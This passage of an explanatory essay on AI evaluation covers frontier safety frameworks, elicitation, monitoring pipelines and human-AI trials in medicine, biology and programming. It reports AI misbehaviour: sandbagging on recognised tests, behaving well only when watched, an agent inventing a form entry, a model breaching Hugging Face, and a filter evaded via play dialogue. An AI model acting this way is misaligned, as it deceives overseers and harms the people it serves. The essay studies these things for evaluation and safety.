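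OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, relies on a margin. It says that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had capabilities at "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds. OpenAI could then no longer make a "cannot" claim about Astra, but it did not make the "can" claim until September 1, after further evaluations.

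The lower-bound wording comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to develop the framework further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting it because models are now reaching thresholds that were only hypothetical when it was written.

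*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Such a threshold does not define a measurand, so two evaluators could pick different adversaries and levels of harm, get opposite results, and both claim to have followed the policy. The scores cover only what the documents commit a company to, and Anthropic's testing in practice may be better or worse than its policy.

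Some of these commitments now have legal force. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means that it carries over to real conditions. Those conditions should resemble what a determined adversary would do if the claim is that a model cannot do something, and ordinary use if the claim is about what users will get.

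*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the EU), contains the clearest official statement that the best score is not always the right target. It advises outside evaluators that elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities" and that they should bring out abilities to the level their question requires. If they are testing a product for customers, the prompts and style of interaction should approximate real use. They should still elicit with care, because a formatting error that no customer would meet can also distort an estimate of typical performance.

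The network recommends average accuracy for the typical case and "worst-case statistics" for assessing risk. An evaluator has to work out which end of the scale is the worst case. It is the model's highest score when the task is to design a weapon, but its lowest when the task is to spot someone else designing one.

The American standards agency NIST addresses similar topics in AI 800-2, voluntary guidance that begins with defining an evaluation's objective and choosing benchmarks to suit it. NIST presented the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The network's July document still cites the draft.

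### When a test can support "cannot"

If the best observed score is only a lower bound, a low score can support a "cannot" claim only when combined with a further argument. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, gives the most careful account of that argument in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* The paper defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden ways into a program) a coding model plants in a company's software each month. Evaluators cannot count those in advance, so they build a similar task, get the model to plant as many backdoors there as it can, and extrapolate.

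Evaluators cannot test the people they are worried about, so they use a stand-in group that is at least as dangerous. For terrorists who work alone, Redwood imagines a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. Redwood calls this human-bounding elicitation, and judging it requires comparing the labor and skills of the two groups.

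This is less demanding than finding the true maximum. The red team may miss the best configuration, as long as the adversaries would miss it too. But a hundred contractors with similar training may all overlook a trick that one of many thousands of amateurs stumbles upon and posts online. The comparison is most convincing when the adversaries are few and don't benefit from other people's discoveries.

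Redwood also assumes a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. No red team can stand in for the whole research community, which may publish a much better scaffold next year. If the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test whenever techniques improve, and respond if the result gets worse. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot take them back, and a test would have to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

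The red team deals with human adversaries, but the model itself may do better in deployment than in the test. It might recognize the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have some leftover reluctance to do harm, or imitate a person's approach to the task when another method would suit it better. Redwood calls the attempt to rule out such surprises generalization-bounding elicitation and describes two ways to do it.

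One method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. That training should remove reluctance that shows up throughout it, but may not remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests. The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model sandbags on the training examples as well as on the test, the training penalizes the sandbagging, and the penalty changes the model's behavior.

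Each of these conditions can fail. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and put five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, training doesn't address the sandbagging. Human graders also can't penalize poor work if they don't recognize it as poor. And because models and people can work differently, human demonstrations may teach the model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

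Redwood thought that models at the time were hardly capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That premise is weaker now. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Recognizing the test is the part of sandbagging that models used to find difficult, though a model that recognizes a test may not sandbag on it. Developers can check their methods by training a model to hide an ability and then trying to recover it. Redwood warns that a model trained to underperform may differ from one that learned to do so on its own, and that nobody can run this check for an ability they have never observed.

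The part of the argument about humans is therefore fairly strong when the model runs on secure servers and the adversaries are few and identifiable. Redwood itself calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and a low score from a model that might be sandbagging is still hard to interpret.

### Products for experts

Using maximal performance for safety claims and typical performance for product claims is a reasonable first guess, but it is often wrong. Products for expert users are a simple exception.

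In the earlier example of the invented models A and B, B had the higher typical performance in the general population, 53.6 to 49.7, because few people configured A well. The result would be different for a firm of specialists that does 90 percent of its work in the full scaffold and 10 percent in chat with a tool for running code. A's typical performance there would be 0.90 × 78 + 0.10 × 62 = 76.4, and B's would be 59.6. The firm still needs an average over its own use, but that average is close to the maximum. A vendor who quoted figures for the general public would steer the firm toward B, the worse model for its work.

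People who can easily check answers are another exception. Suppose a model proves a theorem on one attempt in ten, and a mathematician has software that tells her whether a proof is correct. If the attempts are independent, her chance of getting at least one correct proof from 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Because she can pick out a correct proof, the best of the 20 is the result she ordinarily gets. For someone who asks for medical advice and cannot tell which of 20 answers is right, the relevant figure is the 10 percent chance that a single answer is right.

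### Early warning from a single success

The best result anyone can get today may be what ordinary users get next year. Kapoor and colleagues use this to argue for what they call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long, messy task in real conditions and study closely what it does. A benchmark needs many tasks to estimate average performance, but a researcher who wants to find out what is possible can spend far more on a single task and step in when something irrelevant gets in the way, such as a web form designed to block bots.

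In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy (certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review) than in the programming. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual computer and accounts. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees, and the researchers did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

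The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. The app was not very good. Its sound switch did nothing, and its screenshot in the store had visible formatting errors.

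The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, found cheaper ways to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could reduce the total tenfold. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, and warned that app stores should prepare for a lot of spam.

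One run is enough for that warning because a spammer doesn't need a reliable agent. If only one submission in ten succeeded, each published app would still cost just $250 to build and submit. But we can infer little from the run about how often the agent would succeed. The app was simple and Apple raised no substantive objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and they recommend also reporting success rates for a given budget or number of attempts where evaluators can afford it.

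It is less certain how quickly a best case becomes an ordinary one. Typical performance catches up when people start using the better configuration, usually because a company has built it into a product and they no longer need eight hours to set it up. Some results will spread slowly because they remain expensive or depend on expert help. Kapoor and colleagues also say in an essay version of their paper that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. An early warning is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show when the best case will become ordinary.

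### How a model behaves, and how well it guards

The agent filled in the telephone number field on Apple's form with a made-up number, one reserved for use in fiction. It didn't ask the researchers for a number, though it had asked them for help with its login details. A company that lets such an agent fill in official forms needs to know how often it makes up a number, since it was already clear that a language model can.

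This is a question about propensity, so the safety claim depends on typical use, although safety claims usually depend on maximal performance. The tester needs to know how often the model behaves this way, averaged over the situations in which people will deploy it, with special attention to rare and serious cases. The App Store run shows that the invention happened once, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. The researchers also suspect that their setup contributed, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

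OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists possible safety claims about both capability and propensity. A company might argue that a model lacks the capability to carry out harmful tasks on its own, which requires measuring maximal performance. It might instead argue that the model consistently follows instructions or applies human values, which requires measuring propensity. Evidence for one claim can be useless for the other. For example, testers may remove a model's refusal training to find its maximal performance, but results from the altered model don't show how often the released one would do harm.

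Letting a model know it is being tested also affects claims about capability and propensity differently. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it. They argue that this doesn't undermine a test of capability, because success on the task shows the ability either way. It is a serious problem for a test of propensity, since a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Their argument about capability covers only successes, because a model that knew about the test and failed might have been sandbagging.

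When a model serves as a safety filter, its best score can be misleading. Suppose a company uses a second model to read every request and block those that ask for help with weapons. In the lab, with long instructions and high reasoning effort, the filter catches 99 of 100 harmful requests. That setup is too expensive to run on all traffic, so the company deploys a faster one that catches 95. Then an attacker discovers that the deployed filter catches only 40 of 100 such requests if they are written as dialogue for a play. The safety claim depends on the 40, because it needs the lowest score that an adversary can force in the configuration the company runs.

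Real monitoring systems involve the same compromise. OpenAI's 2026 account of pacing its development describes lightweight detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that use more compute. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed for whatever it monitors. Evaluators have to test such a system as a whole, because the investigators can't catch attacks that the detectors miss. If the detectors catch 90 percent of attacks and the investigators recognize 99 percent of the cases they receive, the system catches about 89 percent of attacks.

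Whether 89 percent is acceptable depends on what the company has claimed. A claim that no harmful request gets through would be false. OpenAI's framework also allows a weaker claim, that monitoring catches malicious users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. To check that claim, a tester should measure how often whole attacks succeed instead of multiplying the rates for single requests. Multiplying an 11 percent chance of slipping past over ten requests would imply that an attacker who needs ten harmful answers in a row almost never gets them, but this assumes that the requests are independent, and a trick that worked once will probably work again.

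### One user in a million

Typical performance is a poor guide to misuse mainly because so many people use these models. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one in a million of them finds a configuration that produces dangerous help, that is 1,200 people.

An average would not reveal these 1,200 users. Even if the configuration raised the model's score on a dangerous task from 0 to 100, typical performance across all users would rise by only 0.0001 points. A study that observed 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1 percent chance of including any of the 1,200. If one of them posts the prompt on a popular forum, the share of users who use it will rise above one in a million.

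The same arithmetic applies to propensity. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of ten million, and 1.2 billion users each have one conversation a week, about 120 people will receive such an answer every week. Ordinary test sets are too small to find a behavior that rare.

Critics can reasonably object that basing safety decisions on maximal scores alone exaggerates the real risk. Most of the 1,200 users who find the configuration will be curious or bored. If one user in 10,000 had serious criminal intentions, and such users were as likely as anyone else to find the configuration, the expected number of criminals among the 1,200 would be 0.12, and the chance of at least one would be about 11 percent. A criminal who did get the help would still have to obtain materials, work without accidents and avoid the police. Evaluators also often get their maximum from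 a version of the model that never refuses, which no customer can use.

The calculation understates the risk, because people who want dangerous help go looking for it and so will be far more common among those who find it than among users in general. The objection is otherwise correct against anyone who treats a maximal score as a forecast of harm. OpenAI's framework avoids this mistake by separating the report on what a model can do from the report on its safeguards, then judging the risk that remains given both.

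If a strong red team cannot get dangerous help from a model even with its refusals removed, the company hardly needs to estimate how many criminals there are or how well its filters work. If the red team succeeds, the company needs those estimates, because the maximal score alone doesn't measure how much harm to expect. Part of the exaggeration of risk also comes from choosing the wrong elicitation budget. A result that required access to the weights and a month of expert fine-tuning is relevant to deciding whether to publish the weights, but it is much weaker evidence of what an amateur could do through a chat window.

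Caution can delay AI development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, while Astra's abilities were still uncertain and after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, critics could have blamed part of that delay on an exaggerated reading of its test results. Further evaluations confirmed the concern within a month, but a single case can't show how many other alarms would be false.

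## Measuring typical performance

To find out what users will get from a model, an evaluator needs its average score across the ways they set it up and the requests they make. Since no one can score every conversation, the evaluator samples requests, runs the product on them, scores the answers, and weights the scores by how common each kind of request is. A mistake at any step can still produce a plausible number, so the evaluator has to look for signs of error.

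### Users and their requests

Suppose a city plans to offer residents a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, school places and housing benefit. Two evaluators who test it "on residents" could draw quite different samples unless they agree on whether to include residents who write in Polish or council staff who use the chatbot on a resident's behalf. They also need to agree on which months to cover, since questions about school places arrive mostly before the deadline, and on what counts as success. It is easier to score whether the chatbot's answer is correct than whether the resident sends in the right form on time, which is the outcome the city cares about.

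Evaluators who skip this step often end up using questions written by experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) points out that many biology benchmarks use such technical questions, yet people read the scores as a guide to how useful a model will be to novices. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. One simple check is to shuffle twenty test questions with twenty messages from real users. If someone who hasn't seen them before can tell which are which, the test questions are a poor sample of what users ask.

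The best source of requests is the product's own records. The evaluator should remove personal details and draw whole conversations at random from the full period. Picking out complaints would make the product look worse than it is, and clear, well-written questions would make it look better. Even a random sample leaves out people who gave up on the chatbot or never tried it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that data from wide deployment are plentiful and cheap but typically have such selection effects.

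Real opening messages also tend to leave out information the model needs. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap and notes that doctors close it by asking questions. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which, for 66 of them, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. A test that starts from a tidy case summary gives the model information it would otherwise have to ask for.

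Replaying recorded conversations doesn't fully solve this problem. If the new model asks a question that the old one did not, the resident's next recorded message no longer fits. The evaluator then needs someone to answer for the resident, and that person may be more patient or better informed than the resident was.

The way people use a product also changes over time. They bring harder requests once they find that the product can handle them, and a sample from last year will miss those. The evaluator can draw a small new sample every month and compare the share of each kind of request with the original. If only the shares have changed, the evaluator can correct the average by reweighting the existing scores, but if new kinds of request have appeared, the evaluator has to score some of them.

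### Rewording questions when there are no records

A new product has no records to sample, so the evaluator can ask intended users how they would phrase each question, or reword a fixed set of questions, usually with the help of another language model.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of how much the wording of instructions affects models' scores. Benchmarks at the time typically gave every model the same single instruction for a task. Mizrahi and colleagues collected about 5,000 rewordings of these instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. For each model and task, they calculated the average score across all wordings and the maximum score, from the best wording. These are simplified measures of typical and maximal performance, in which only the instruction varies and every wording counts equally.

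They recommended the average to developers presenting a new model, because it keeps one lucky instruction from deciding the result. They recommended the maximum to people building an application around a fixed instruction, who can search for the best one and use it every time. Such a builder should then check the winning instruction on new examples, since it may have won partly by luck. For a product that has to cope with many different prompts, they proposed a combined score:

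maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, the model Falcon scored 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged 0.17, so its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32.

Rankings changed with the wording too. On one task, a model ranked first out of 11 with one instruction and ninth with another that meant the same. For 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two wordings that produced mostly opposite rankings. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's score by 28 points and raised the score of a larger model from the same family by 46.

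Those models are long out of date, and the scoring may explain part of the effect. On two of the three benchmarks, an answer counted only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model could lose the point if the prompt's wording led it to add a few friendly words. Later work still supports the main finding. Jo and Wilson found that wording had large effects on small open models, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that sensitivity to rewording still varied substantially among models released up to mid-2026, with modest improvements in the latest ones.

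Some benchmarks now routinely use several wordings of each task. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) do this for all ten Italian tasks in *Evalita-LLM*, but during development they discard any prompt that none of their trial models follows well. This is sensible for comparing models, but it would bias an estimate of typical performance upward, because real users still send confusing messages.

Automatic rewording can also change the question. Mizrahi and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand and rejected 10 percent on one benchmark and about 16 percent on another. Removing the rejected ones hardly changed the models' rankings, so they concluded that evaluators could skip the check. But that finding applies to rankings, and an estimate of typical performance needs accurate scores. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a study of medical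 advice, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a physician review 60 rewordings of patients' cases and replaced eight that had altered the content or the urgency. Without that check, a model that gave calmer advice because the reworded message was calmer would have wrongly appeared careless.

### The product as shipped

Evaluators usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it text directly. Most of the public uses a chatbot, to which the company may add extra instructions, a memory of earlier chats, a search tool and a default reasoning effort. To measure typical performance, the evaluator should test the chatbot with its default settings.

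*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that scores obtained through an API do not reliably describe the chatbot's performance. The paper also cites evidence that identical prompts can get different responses in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because those products personalize their answers. An evaluator who can't run the whole test through the chatbot can run fifty requests through both the API and the chatbot and compare the scores.

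As *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, companies also make many updates silently, so a model can change while its name stays the same. The evaluator should record the date of every run and repeat a small fixed set of requests at the beginning and end of the study. If the average score on that set changes by more than chance would explain, the study has probably tested two versions of the product.

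A dispute about ChatGPT Health shows how much a test's format can affect its results. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies. The test required it to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave similar cases to several 2026 models in different formats. On an asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct letter in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts where it could answer in its own words.

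Natural conversation does not always bring out a model's best performance. In a second experiment, which used the original study's 60 cases, six models averaged 81.8 percent with the exam-style prompt and 78.7 percent with patient-style messages and free-text answers. They did best, at 84.4 percent, when they received patient-style messages but had to answer with a letter. On the four clear emergencies, they appeared to give advice that was not urgent enough 17 percent of the time in the exam format and 50 percent of the time in free text.

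Much of that difference may come from the scoring. Every free-text answer scored as too relaxed had told the patient to get care the same day, which the scale placed under "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many answers also told the patient to go at once if they had some further symptom, and a single-message test can't show what happens next. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to score such advice, and should have someone with the right expertise check a sample of the scores.

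Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They also ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, which may be well above what an ordinary user gets by default. Their results are therefore good evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence about the answers patients get.

An exam-style prompt also makes the test obvious, and the model may behave differently when it detects one. Comparing answers to real users' messages with answers to exam-style versions of the same requests can reveal a difference, but not whether the format or the model's detection of the test caused it. A better check is to mix test answers with answers from live conversations about similar requests, and have graders score them without knowing their source. If the live answers are clearly worse, the test fails to capture something about ordinary use, even if the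 evaluator can't yet tell what.

### Single attempts and repeated runs

A resident who asks about a parking permit normally gets one answer, so the evaluator should score one attempt. Running the test several times only helps to estimate the average more precisely. If the evaluator keeps the best of three runs, perhaps because the other two "had problems", the result is no longer typical performance. The usual sign of this is that a fresh run scores lower. If residents ask again after a bad answer, the evaluator should score the second attempt as part of the same conversation.

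Repeated runs can also give false confidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses two sources of variation in a score: the randomness in a model's output and the choice of test questions. Repetition reduces only the first. If the city's chatbot always answers the same 60 of 100 sampled questions correctly, five runs will give 60 percent every time. Another 100 questions could easily give 52 or 68, since the margin of error from sampling 100 questions is about 10 points either way. Adding questions usually improves an estimate of the average more than repeating the old ones.

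### Weighting by use

The evaluator also has to decide what to average over, such as requests or people. Suppose ten council employees send the chatbot 90 requests each, and 100 residents send one each. The chatbot succeeds on 80 percent of the employees' requests and 50 percent of the residents'. Its score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 percent when averaged over requests, but about 53 percent when averaged over people. The first figure helps estimate how much work the chatbot does, but a city that wants to know how well the chatbot serves the typical person should use the second.

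Weights also let the evaluator study rare requests without distorting the average. If 1 percent of questions come from people facing eviction, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three such questions. The evaluator can collect 100 more, score them separately, and still give them a weight of 1 percent. If the chatbot gets 80 percent of ordinary questions right and 40 percent of those about eviction, the weighted average is 79.6 percent. Pooling 300 ordinary questions with 100 about eviction, without weights, would give 70 percent. A reader can catch this mistake by comparing the mix of questions in the test with the mix in the records.

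### The spread and the worst cases

An average of 79.6 percent would hide the poor performance on eviction questions, so the evaluator should also report scores by group and by kind of request, how much results vary between runs and wordings, and the worst failures.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a fairly complete set of twelve metrics in four groups: consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), robustness (whether the agent copes with faults and rewording), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). The Princeton comment, which several of the same researchers sent to NIST in March 2026, describes 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models and reports an error in how an earlier version calculated consistency, which makes it the better source for consistency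 figures.

The researchers used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 τ-bench tasks with known errors. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, then tried five rewordings, deliberate tool failures and changes to data formats. To measure consistency of outcome, they took the share p of runs in which the agent solved a task, calculated (2p − 1)², and averaged this over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task it solves in every run, 0.36 on a task it solves in four runs out of five, and 0.04 on a task it solves in three.

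The measure distinguishes between agents that have the same average. If one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and another solves each of the 100 in three runs out of five, both average 60 percent, but their consistency scores are 1 and 0.04. A company can give a person the 40 tasks that the first agent always fails, but it can't tell in advance which tasks the second agent will fail. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. With only five runs, the measure also somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent with a random 50 percent chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

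Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Recent models estimated more accurately how likely they were to be right and broke fewer rules, but they were still inconsistent from run to run. Most handled technical faults well but performed worse when instructions were reworded.

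These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with a single scaffold, and companies have since released stronger models. The findings give good reason to measure reliability separately, but they are a poor guide to how reliable a particular current product will be.

The Princeton University researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide a rare disaster. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of breaking a rule and the average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks, always with maximum severity, still scores 0.99. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to report worst-case outcomes and how severe the failures were. For the city, that means describing in plain words the worst answers, such as the one that gave a tenant the wrong date for a court hearing.

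### Putting people in the test

All these steps measure what the product does with a request. But the claim is often about what a person achieves with the product, and people may leave out important facts, misread a good answer or ignore it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI through the interface they would really use. Dividing the score of people with the AI by the score of people without it shows how much the AI helped, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

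*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an Oxford study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 answers.

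The models also did the scenarios alone, with the full text in front of them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
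| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing what to do, and significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Someone who saw only the models' scores would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal.

The conversations show where the exchanges between participants and models failed. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants began with only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but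 one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated results also hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. An evaluator who uses simulated users to save money should therefore check them against at least a small group of real users.

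The study ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Participants used them through APIs in a chat window built for research, and none of the participants were ill. Newer models would probably do better without a user, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap would widen. A chatbot that asks for missing symptoms might narrow that gap.

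A newer trial tested a product designed along those lines. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults in the United States, through the Google Health App, either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an agent that prepares people for a doctor's visit in structured steps. Clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and more of its users felt prepared. But users took the survey right after the conversation, so it can't show whether their visits went better.

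Measured performance also depends on the choice of users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. The cases differed from the Oxford scenarios, so the students' medical training may not explain the whole difference between the two trials. Still, using either trial to predict results for the other's users would be a mistake.

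### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, this one on misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. The experiment had 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone took a short course in using language models beforehand, but no one taught them laboratory skills.

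Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent) and got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with the models) to 2.62.

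The trial was too small to settle whether the models helped with the core tasks, because so few people finished them. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. With the success rate they actually saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

The novices also didn't get everything they could out of the models. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial fairly reflects how beginners worked at the time, but not what a determined person could learn to do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They had turned off the models' safety classifiers, so the novices had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers would. A similar trial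 today could give quite different results, because people have become more practiced at using models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes in designing DNA sequences, one of the places where the novices got stuck.

### Programmers with and without AI

In software development, such a result can quickly become outdated. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

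Programmers in a study by Becker and colleagues expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers' impressions were about 40 points off, which is a good reason not to measure typical performance by asking users how much a product helps. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the slowdown might be particular to experienced people working on large, demanding projects, and that better models or better use of existing ones could reverse it.

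METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 programmers, newer tools and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Ten programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4 percent less. The ranges around both estimates included no effect, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning programmers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

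METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI would have sped up most, so the true saving was probably larger. Time had also become harder to measure, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running.

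The tools had also changed which tasks people chose to do. If AI lets a researcher build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, it saves a lot of time, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and only about 2 percent of those METR emailed did. METR's own staff, who knew about the programmers' mistaken impressions in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

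## Measuring maximal performance

An evaluator can always try another prompt or add another tool, so the search for a model's best score has no natural stopping point. Before starting, the evaluator has to decide whose best effort the maximum should represent. Otherwise the search will stop only when they run out of money or patience.

### Setting the budget

The limits on skill, access and compute have to be those of a particular person or group. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, distinguishes between knowing how to get good results from models and knowing the subject well enough to ask the right question and recognize a wrong answer. An adversary may have only one of these skills.

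The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among large AI developers, advises evaluators to put in about as much effort as the relevant adversaries realistically would. Two hypothetical budgets for testing whether a model can find security flaws show how much this advice can change an evaluation.

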